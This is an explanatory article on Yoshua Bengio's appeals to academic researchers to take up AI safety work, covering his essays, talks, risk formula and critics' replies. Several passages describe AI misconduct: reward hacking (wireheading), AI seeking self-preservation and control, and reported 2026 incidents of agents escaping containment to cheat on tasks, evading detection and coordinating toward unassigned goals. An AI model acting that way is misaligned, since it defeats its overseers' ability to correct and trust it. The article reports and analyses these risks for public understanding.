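# Yoshua Bengio's appeals to academic machine learning researchers to work on AI safety

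## What Bengio asked of other researchers, and how he came to ask it

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the Université de Montréal, helped found deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In deep learning, large networks of simple computing units learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, which claims on its *Future Students Welcome Page* to have the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers in the world.

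Since the spring of 2023, Bengio has urged other researchers to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. His appeals concern AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against human intentions. Much of it deals with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and agreements that decide how people build and use AI. Bengio had spent most of his own career on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable.

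### The change of mind

Bengio gave his fullest account of the change in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began by correcting a 31 May headline on the BBC's website, which reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field who had built their identity around doing something useful. He was asking himself whether his research still matched his values.

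Bengio had encountered the arguments for worry years earlier. In 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people may lose control of machines more capable than themselves if the machines' goals differ from theirs. Bengio followed the reasoning but did not change his work. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that the benefits would surely come first, and that it would be hard to design safety mechanisms for systems whose form nobody yet knew. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he left it to them and kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He was interested in the social effects of AI and helped start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017, but his concerns then were issues such as discrimination and autonomous weapons.

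When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, although he thought its underlying design had probably changed little apart from more computing power and more or better training. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning still missing. Together, these led him to cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. (In June he had given the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence, so the figures are rough.) According to TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, the adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring.

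During those months he signed the open letter that asked for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. At this stage he was very worried about misuse, because someone with little money or skill could retune a harmless model for malicious ends, or turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting rather than only answering questions. He then read more of the safety literature and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", which became the basis for his later appeals. Researchers were racing to build such agents anyway, and he included himself among them "until now".

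Bengio has told this story several times since, and his emphasis has changed. In the 2023 essay, he mentions his grandchild, then 20 months old, after the argument about timelines. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented love for his children and grandchild as what had forced the change, against his previous beliefs, and said such a change is "very hard for academics to digest".

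He was franker still about his earlier inaction in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had known for more than a decade about the risk of losing control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. One of his own students, David Krueger, had pressed the subject on him. But Bengio was working on making AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He said money was not the reason. Krueger seems to have influenced him only slowly. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview that the journalist Garrison Lovely recorded in autumn 2023, Bengio recalled supervising Krueger's master's degree and not paying much attention to these worries. Good arguments from a student in his own group and from a respected colleague's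 book had therefore failed to move him for years, and most of the researchers he later addressed were in roughly the same position.

### The essays of 2023

In May 2023 Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on his website. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The essay was public, but he organized it in a way that suited scientific scrutiny, with numbered hypotheses and claims, counter-arguments and rebuttals. He made only a brief request for research, writing "Much more research in AI safety is needed", at both the technical and policy levels. His example was a ban on giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which legislators would have to enact.

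Some passages of the essay apply more directly to researchers' work. Bengio thought it worthwhile to slow AI research "in directions of high risk", so long as work on areas such as medicine and climate continued. He also wanted designers to avoid building survival instincts into AI and to avoid making systems that look and behave like people. A researcher could read this as advice about which projects to drop, but the essay does not advise anyone to leave capabilities research for safety research.

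On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic, one commenter on a copy of *How Rogue AIs May Arise* hoped that Bengio and Hinton would push some of the leading machine learning researchers they knew into AI safety, or at least make the subject more respectable among them. Bengio had not announced any such plan in the essay.

The *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* followed in June. Bengio wrote it as a dialogue with someone who sees no reason to worry, and the first thing he asked for was an exercise. He addressed a poll to "AI and policy experts" and invited them to put probabilities on four statements:

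- within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI (one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) at a cost that a midsize company can afford;
- given that, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic;
- given that, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- if either happens, existing defences will still protect us.

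The experts were to answer, read the dialogue, and then answer again.

At the end of the FAQ, he called for more attention to all AI risks, more investment "in both technical and policy research", and regulatory bodies that work for the common good. Elsewhere in it, he named research he would like to see, including tools for detecting goals that an AI system has formed without anyone setting them, and AI that answers questions truthfully and has no goals. He also suggested that developers of the most powerful general systems should perhaps keep the code, the trained parameters and some of the engineering tricks private. This may be the FAQ's most demanding idea for researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

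Bengio also speaks of duty in the FAQ, where he wrote that "our individual moral duty" is to put more thought, care and action into balancing the prevention of future harm with the progress of society. The "our" is broad, and nothing in the sentence singles out professors or mentions careers. A few paragraphs earlier, he had held up climate activists as people who keep going when the odds look bad. These two essays, the best known of his appeals, therefore support the fairly modest reading that Bengio wanted far more safety and policy research and thought everyone had some obligation to help, but did not tell academics to change field.

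Of Bengio's 2023 texts, the August essay is addressed most directly to his peers. He wrote to AI researchers as one of them ("As AI researchers, we must...") and wanted to know why rational colleagues with similar values disagreed so sharply. He asked for a change of attitude rather than any particular piece of research. People on both sides, himself included, were to examine the emotions behind their certainty, avoid overconfident statements, and accept that they might have been wrong. This ruled out both announcing certain doom and dismissing other people's fears as science fiction. He ended by asking the field to discuss seriously the question "what if we succeed?" and the possibility that dangerous superhuman abilities will arrive sooner than expected.

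### Talks and interviews, autumn 2023 to 2024

Bengio could be blunter in conversation. He told Lovely that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had gone from something like 0.1% to maybe 5%, but he laughed as he said it, so the numbers are only an impression. He also argued that society has to decide what "even scientists should be doing or not doing", as it already does in biology, where researchers may not run whatever experiment they like. He wanted criminal penalties for deliberately working towards AI systems that could overpower humanity and would, by design, have their own self-interest. This goes well beyond a plea for humility, though lawmakers would have to carry it out.

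*‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, an October 2023 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discussed taboos among AI researchers and why leading researchers disagree about the danger. Its headline included Bengio's proposal for a "humanity defense organization", which The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* described as a way to reduce threats to democracy and national security.

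In December 2023, Bengio gave two lectures that presented technical problems to people who might solve them. One was *Mathematical challenges towards safe AI*, a public lecture at the winter meeting of the Canadian Mathematical Society in Montreal. In the abstract, Bengio observed that nobody knows how to design "provably safe and controllable AI systems", and he proposed looking for probabilistic guarantees of safety that would improve as computing power grows. The abstract doesn't try to recruit mathematicians, but they could recognise this as an open problem in their own field, which may interest them more than an exhortation would.

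Days later, he gave a keynote, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, at the Alignment Workshop in New Orleans. As he acknowledged, much of the audience already knew the case for worry. He called for "sufficient investments" in alignment and control, particularly from governments, and spent most of the talk on his own technical programme, pointing out where the mathematics was unfinished. He did not ask anyone to switch fields. The closest thing to such a request came from an audience member from MIT, whose doctoral work was on a related approach and who said that more people should work on it.

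In a 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast, a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, Bengio said he was still studying the gap between deep learning and human intelligence, as he had for most of his career, but now to understand what could go wrong with AI and how to prevent it. This set a kind of example for other professors, who could more easily change the purpose of their research than start again in a new discipline.

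Bengio made a larger request in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. By then he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, with more than 70 experts, and had debated the subject many times, often with LeCun. He called for "a massive collective effort" to find methods of alignment and control that would still work on systems smarter than people. This time he named the scientific community explicitly, though alongside everyone else. He did not want capabilities research to stop altogether, and he thought there were enough resources for both if the safety work started at once.

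In the TIME interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Pillay (2024) asked him whether it is unethical to advance the most capable models at a leading AI company. Bengio found the question tricky. He replied that making AI safe will itself take advances in machine learning, since a system has to be very good at understanding what people want and what its actions will cause. Capabilities work is therefore "okay if you are also matching the development in safety". This is the clearest standard he has offered to an individual researcher, and it permits a good deal of capabilities work, but in his opinion the leading companies were not meeting it.

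### Recruits and governments, 2025 and 2026

Bengio ended his April 2025 talk with a direct request to come and work on safety. He told the audience that he had started a nonprofit to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true rather than to imitate or please people. "We are recruiting mostly on the technical side", he said, and he asked those interested to "please reach out". The nonprofit, LawZero, launched publicly that June.

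He repeated the invitation in the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the project needed "more research engineers, more researchers" to build the system faster. By this point he had separate requests for separate audiences. The interviewers' own summary lists them:

| Audience | Request |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Consider working at LawZero |
| Companies | Invest in simple, public experiments that show AI pursuing goals nobody gave it |
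| Governments | Stop treating AI as a normal technology, and fund research on verifying international treaties |
| Everyone | Turn frustration into action |

Bengio pressed hardest for companies not to design their next AI system with one they could not trust. His general call to researchers in 2023 had become an opening at a particular organisation with its own technical plan. This request is more concrete than anything in the essays but narrower, because a researcher can accept everything Bengio says about the danger and still doubt that Scientist AI is the right response. He allowed for that, arguing that with so much at stake people should try several approaches.

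Bengio has not told academics that they must leave the university to work on AI safety. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents*, he was asked why he had never joined a major AI company. He answered that academia had let him work for a mission he "felt good about". He had created LawZero because he thought safety did not get enough attention in industry.

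On 23 September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identified him as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI; the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same meeting. He was now speaking to governments, and only governments can grant the requests in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted licences and liability insurance for the most advanced AI, as in aviation or nuclear energy, along with a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He also asked for "true scientific independence from the companies" and for joint work on AI that is safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee it. He made no separate appeal to university researchers. Scientists outside the companies would serve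 as the independent experts to whom a developer would have to show that a system is safe to train and deploy.

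## His argument that the danger justifies changing research direction

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argued that people could build a dangerous autonomous AI, and in the FAQ a month later he offered a way to estimate the probability of catastrophe. His argument that this danger is a reason to do different research is spread across the FAQ, the August essay and later interviews, and he never wrote it out as carefully.

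### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. He mostly takes this as given, reporting a scientific consensus. He says a doubter would have to believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that computational functionalism is false. Computational functionalism is the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that could run on different kinds of hardware. Someone could accept that the brain is a machine and still reject functionalism, so the hypothesis depends on both claims.

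The second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence. He argues that a program can read the whole internet, copy itself to other computers and pool what the copies learn. Engineers already train large networks across many machines in a similar way. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind that trained the leading language models of 2023, draws about a million. In August he added that speech carries only 39 bits per second between people. He concedes that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks. His reasons make it plausible that a machine able to learn as well as a person would soon overtake people, but they aren't evidence about when anyone will build one.

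From the hypotheses he draws three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles behind superintelligence.

For the first claim, Bengio points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, already produces AI that pursues goals. He assumes the same methods will work once the system is superintelligent. The second claim is true almost by definition, because he calls an autonomous system potentially rogue if it *could* cause catastrophic harm. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill much of the population, because nobody explained clearly enough what counts as harm. The third claim requires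 only that alignment can fail, and he cites two decades of safety research that found alignment difficult.

Bengio says that all three claims concern what could happen. To argue that this possibility is a serious risk, he describes four ways a rogue AI might arise in practice.

The simplest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. A nuclear weapon takes huge capital and expertise, but building a rogue AI from a published recipe might take only affordable hardware and one person who wants to kill on a large scale. Bengio assumed that the recipe would become public and that computing would stay cheap. He thought this route alone was reason enough "to invest massively" in policy and research.

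The second route is an accident caused by the subgoals an AI adopts to reach the goal it was given. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio admits that researchers understand this process less well than human malice, and that nobody knows how severe the harm from a given misalignment would be.

An AI might also learn to cheat its reward system and then put continued reward above everything else. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and eventually starves. Bengio compares it to a company that is told to maximise profit within the law and then lobbies to change the law. He offers the comparison to build intuition, and it can't show how likely an AI is to behave this way.

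The last route to rogue AI is competition. Companies and armies keep and copy the systems that perform best. If autonomy improves performance and regulators don't penalize it, many rounds of selection will produce more autonomous AI, even though nobody set out to build a rogue one.

By 2026 there was some evidence for the accidental routes to catastrophe. That September, Bengio discussed recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The systems were not superhuman and the harm was far from catastrophic, but in 2023 he had needed invented examples to make the same point.

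The accidental and deliberate routes to dangerous AI require different research. Better alignment methods could stop accidents, but a person who wants a dangerous AI can leave those methods out. Bengio's most concrete argument concerns the deliberate route, so it supports work on governance and access more than technical work on alignment.

### The poll and its formula

The FAQ's poll asks for four probabilities, each on the assumption that society makes no relevant structural or regulatory change:

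- **PA**: people learn to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years.
- **PB**: given A, someone deliberately directs it towards catastrophe.
- **PC**: given A, someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **PD**: given A and either B or C, existing defences hold.

Bengio then approximates the risk of catastrophe as

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, so 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one of them does. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

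With the invented values PA = 0.5, PB = 0.3, PC = 0.4 and PD = 0.8, the chance of neither B nor C is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 0.58. The risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.058, or 5.8%. If better defences raise PD to 0.95, the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.0145, or 1.45%. Improving the defences from 80% to 95% reliability cuts the risk to a quarter because they then fail 5% of the time instead of 20%.

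The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true. They probably aren't, since cheap and unregulated access would make both more likely. If B happened only when C did, the chance of at least one would be 0.4 and the risk 4%. If they never happened together, that chance would be 0.7 and the risk 7%. The formula also uses the same PD for both, although defences that stop a lone attacker may not stop a misaligned AI, and vice versa.

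Because nobody knows the four values, Bengio recommends averaging the whole product over a range of answers, for instance from a poll of experts. The result can differ a good deal from averaging each answer separately and then multiplying. Suppose one expert gives PA = 0.9 and PD = 0.6, another gives PA = 0.1 and PD = 1, and both accept the 0.58. Their answers average 0.5 and 0.8, as in the first example, where the risk was 5.8%. But the first expert's answers imply a risk of 20.9% and the second's imply zero, so the average risk is 10.4%. People who expect superhuman AI soon may well also doubt the defences, in which case averaging each answer separately would greatly understate the risk.

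He adds in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This estimate holds if each person with access is an independent source of danger. In the example, the chance of B or C would drop from 58% to about 0.09%, or roughly 670 times smaller. The estimate would fail if the few people who kept access were unusually reckless or power-hungry.

The poll does not cover every danger. An AI that only the richest companies could afford would not make statement A true, and neither would one that could do great harm without being superhuman, although Bengio warns elsewhere in the FAQ that such systems could be dangerous. He had already polled some AI researchers, and he wrote that their answers suggested a significant chance of finding the missing pieces of superhuman AI within a decade, but he gave no figures. The formula is most useful for finding which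 of the four statements two people disagree about.

### From risk to research

Many researchers will have no idea what numbers to enter. Bengio thinks they should act anyway, and in the August essay he explained why with a comparison he credits to Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10%. By Szilard's account, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

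For Bengio, the two men were following different rules, and a researcher needs both. Researchers should not make scientific claims they can't support, but they have to make decisions before the evidence is complete, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on losing control of a superhuman AI. The comparison shows that doubt can be scientifically sound and still be a poor basis for a decision. But it benefits from hindsight, since the chain reaction did turn out to be possible, and one warning that proved correct doesn't show how often a 10% warning deserves Szilard's response.

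Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" in the FAQ. When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should work to clarify them instead of dismissing the scenario. This argument supports research more directly than Szilard's rule does, because research is how people find out whether the danger is real.

He made the point more strongly in the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the probability of disaster might be 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and that because respected people disagree, the precautionary principle requires far more investment in safety research. When the host recalled that Bengio had put the probability of doom at 20% in 2023 and asked for an update, he declined, saying that there were no scientific data from which to calculate one. His refusal contrasts with the 2023 poll, though he did say that even a 1% chance of something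 going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. A threshold that low would justify precautions against many things, though it is easier to accept when the precaution is more research than when it is halting a useful technology.

Bengio thinks the research should start now partly because he expects society to need time to adapt and governments to need time to write and apply rules. Waiting for a clear view of superhuman AI could therefore mean waiting too long. He admits that regulating a technology in advance is hard, but notes that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before the bomb. He also thinks licensing, audits and capability tests can be useful even when nobody knows what final form a technology will take.

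Bengio's other reason is that nobody has a reliable way to control powerful AI. An AI may understand what people want and still not do it. If developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, a capable system may satisfy the measure without doing what they intended. Training an AI on human approval can also teach it to give answers that people like instead of true ones. In 2023 Bengio called the design of powerful AI without goals of its own "an open research problem". If a good method of control already existed, the danger would mainly be a reason to enforce its use, but since none does, somebody has to find one.

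### How his forecasts have aged

The urgency also depends on how soon superhuman AI arrives. In 2023 Bengio estimated that human-level AI (with 90% confidence) and superhuman AI (with 95% confidence) were both 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. He expects superhuman AI to follow human-level AI quickly, because a machine that learned as well as a person would also have the advantages of digital hardware.

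METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. On its original chart this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. If the length kept doubling every four months from then, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028, at the start of Bengio's range.

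The pace of growth is more certain than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. At four months per doubling, such an error would move the 2028 date by only about five months.

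A bigger reservation is that the clearest gains are on tasks whose answers are easy to check, whereas Bengio's definition of superhuman AI covers a vast array of tasks. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR now rates newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Bengio's forecast has held up well so far, and the early part of his range looks more likely than it did in 2023.

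Bengio's ranking of the dangers has changed more than his dates. In the April 2026 interview he said that a dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. The 80,000 Hours summary also includes catastrophic misuse in this comparison, but in the passage itself he was talking about a small group using AI to take power. He had become more hopeful about control because he saw his own Scientist AI project as a technical path to it. The new ranking therefore depends partly on that project working and on developers adopting it.

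In September, Bengio was still warning, in comments to AFP, that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

In the poll's formula, deliberately using AI to set up a dictatorship falls under B, because the FAQ counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe. In the invented example, a perfect solution to accidental misalignment would reduce PC to zero and the risk from 5.8% to 3%. The remaining risk would come from people who use AI to do exactly what they intend. Bengio therefore wants both technical work and international agreements under which countries would develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

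### From "society should invest more" to "you should change your research"

A researcher could accept all of this and still reasonably decide not to change direction. Suppose that raising PD from 0.8 to 0.95 took the combined work of 10,000 researchers. The risk would fall by 4.35 percentage points, and each researcher's average share would be about 1 in 230,000. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, that share equals more than 4,000 lives saved in expectation, so the argument can in principle give an individual a reason to switch. But applying the average to a particular researcher assumes that the field is neglected enough for one more person to matter, that the researcher would be good at the work, and that the results would come in time.

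Bengio says more about time than about any other consideration. His forecasts and his remarks on slow institutions are reasons to begin soon. They can also count against changing research direction, because someone who starts three years of retraining at the end of 2026 will finish within the range of dates he forecasts. In his own project, he deals with this by looking for what he calls an "anytime answer", a plan that produces something usable early and stronger guarantees later if time allows.

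Bengio mostly asserts that safety research is neglected. His 2023 essays call for more investment but don't compare what one more researcher would add in safety with what they would add elsewhere. By 2026 he was naming specific gaps. He told 80,000 Hours that too few people were working on treaty verification, and that he saw few alternatives to patching current systems. He also wanted safety researchers in universities, not just companies, to prioritize public experiments on AI goals that nobody chose. Researchers can act on this advice more easily than on a general call for investment.

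He says least about personal fit. In the same interview, he said that each person has skills to contribute and that he had looked for a way to use his own as a machine learning researcher. He thought changing direction was easier for established scientists. Many of his students seemed to agree about the danger but worried about their careers, families and salaries, which he attributed partly to status and human psychology. These worries concern the consequences of changing direction, and a student who could accept those consequences might still have little talent for safety research.

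Researchers whose work brings dangerous AI closer also have a reason to drop it, whether or not they would be good at safety research. This applied to Bengio's own earlier work on reasoning but hardly applies to someone who builds specialised medical systems. Bengio considers specialised AI much safer, and in the FAQ he wanted society to speed up its beneficial uses.

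## How other researchers answered him

Geoffrey Hinton, another senior researcher, went public in the spring of 2023, as Bengio did. He left Google to warn about the risk of extinction, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that both men had signed. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), they included the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

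In the FAQ, Bengio noted that over 100 professors had signed the statement, in reply to someone who suspects that talk of superhuman AI is hype that serves a few experts and companies. The number of professors is a fair answer to the idea that only a small clique was worried, but it doesn't show that companies gain nothing from such talk, especially since three chief executives also signed. Signing also required little of anyone, since the statement contained no request about research.

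Hinton seems to have changed his mind much as Bengio did. LeCun told Griffiths (2023) that Hinton had expected human-level AI in 50 or 100 years but now thought it might take about 20. Bengio credits Hinton with much of his own argument about the advantages of digital hardware.

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, went further. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of the 24 authors worked at universities. They included Stuart Russell, David Krueger, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They also wrote that the problems they listed "must become central to our field", which concerns every researcher in it, not only those who control budgets. The list included bias and the values of the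 many populations that AI will affect, so some of the money would have gone to work that Bengio's critics also want.

The journal Science published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It includes an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. If safety's share of papers matched its share of funding, giving it one-third of the funding would multiply that proportion by 11 to 33. The paper shows that Bengio had allies well beyond the existing safety community, though it was Russell and Krueger who had been making the case to him.

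### LeCun and the engineering argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears of extinction "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He made a more careful case to Griffiths in June 2023. He said that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", and that nobody can solve it yet because nobody has invented the kind of system that will reach human level. He compared asking for safe AI now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers will build more capable systems step by step, testing each one in a closed environment, and if they can't make one safe, "we're just not going to build it". As precedents, he cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which looked promising in the 1950s until people judged them too dangerous.

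The FAQ contains almost the same objection. Bengio replied that people can be greedy, malicious or simply wrong about the danger. His example was the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which physicists went ahead with despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This precedent seems closer to the present case than his critic's example of nuclear cars, because the builders of the bomb, unlike the builders of nuclear cars, believed they were in a race.

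LeCun also argued that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because people won't want them. In the July 2024 essay, Bengio answered with the examples of fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused horrible side effects. These examples show that companies can profit from a product while other people bear the harm. This is a good answer on incentives, but it is weaker against LeCun's belief in gradual testing. Gradual testing would fail only if abilities jumped between one system and the next, or if a system behaved well in tests and badly afterwards.

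Bengio answered the aviation comparison by saying that the field was already past the Wright brothers' stage. ChatGPT had over 100 million users, and researchers had a working hypothesis for how to build superhuman AI, which was to train current designs to reason better. LeCun disagreed about the designs, but he conceded to Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be so if they reached human level. He wasn't worried, because he expected better systems to replace them within five years, by mid-2028. In late 2026 the leading systems are still language models, and they reason and plan far better than LeCun then thought they could, so by his own reasoning there is now more to worry about.

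LeCun's other argument was that machines won't want to dominate anybody. Evolution gave that desire to chimpanzees and people, he said, but not to orangutans, and engineers need not give it to AI. Bengio agreed that engineers should try not to, but replied that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and to gain control of its surroundings, because both help it reach the goal. He added that somebody could also give it such aims on purpose. This meets LeCun's objection because neither possibility requires an instinct to dominate, but it doesn't settle how strong these tendencies would be in a carefully trained system.

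### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated in person on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates in Toronto, where the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

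Mitchell's reasons were different from LeCun's. She told Griffiths that current systems "have no agency of their own" and that people project minds onto them. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines. She looked into it and found that a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in. She also thought society's layers of institutions and technology would absorb a sudden shock. The only route to catastrophe she found plausible was misuse by bad actors, and she doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful weapon.

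In the FAQ, Bengio answered the point about agency by saying that anyone can wrap a program around a chatbot to make it pursue goals, as hobbyists had done with Auto-GPT. Mitchell was right about the GPT-4 story, but companies have since made agents a standard product, so the lack of agency is no longer very reassuring. Her point about resilience has held up better. Bengio answered that societies built their defences against humans and that nobody knows how well these would hold against a stronger intelligence. That is a reason to study the defences, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

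The Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) page gives the result as a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it isn't known how many people replied. The three-point shift could easily be due to who replied. Most voters still backed Bengio's side, though 92% of the audience had said at the start that they might change their minds.

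Von Wendt's article listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe, and Bengio corrected this in a comment. The figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and he had obtained it from a show of hands among researchers at a reinforcement learning workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The researchers evidently took the technology seriously, but they weren't asked how dangerous it would be.

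### Would other AIs stop a rogue AI?

LeCun also argued that although bad actors may get powerful AI, good people are more numerous and better funded, so they "will have more powerful AI". He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda. On this view, a rogue AI would face many other systems about as capable as itself. This exposes a gap in Bengio's account of how a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe, and his poll hardly allows for it, because the fourth statement is only about whether *existing* defences would hold. Someone could accept that superhuman AI is coming and that somebody will misuse it, yet expect new defensive AI to contain the damage.

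Bengio accepted part of this. In the FAQ he agreed that a large and varied set of safe AIs of similar intelligence would help against a rogue one, but said that nobody knows how to guarantee that those AIs are safe. He worried most about a sudden leap, in which one group finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge computers that already exist, and gets a system so far ahead of all the others that they could not stop it.

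In 2024 he added that an AI may behave badly even if its owner means well, and that attack may be easier than defence. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease might kill them too, but a rogue AI would not face that risk.

These replies show that a rogue AI could defeat a majority of good AIs, but not that it usually would. If progress is gradual and people can align their own systems, LeCun's argument is strong, particularly for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first. But it is an odd reason to ignore safety research, since the good people's AI protects them only if it does what they intend, and somebody has to make sure that it does.

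### The objection from Bengio's own institute

Some of the most detailed criticism came from Montreal. In 2023, the magazine Noema published the essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. Richards, of McGill University, is a member of Mila, as are Lajoie and Sridhar, who teach at Bengio's university. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

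Richards and colleagues argue that greater intelligence is not usually what drives other species extinct. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably wiped out many animals, even though the animals were more intelligent. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they think none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with its power, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if robots ran everything from mining to chip-making. Robotics improves slowly, and each step towards such an economy would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene.

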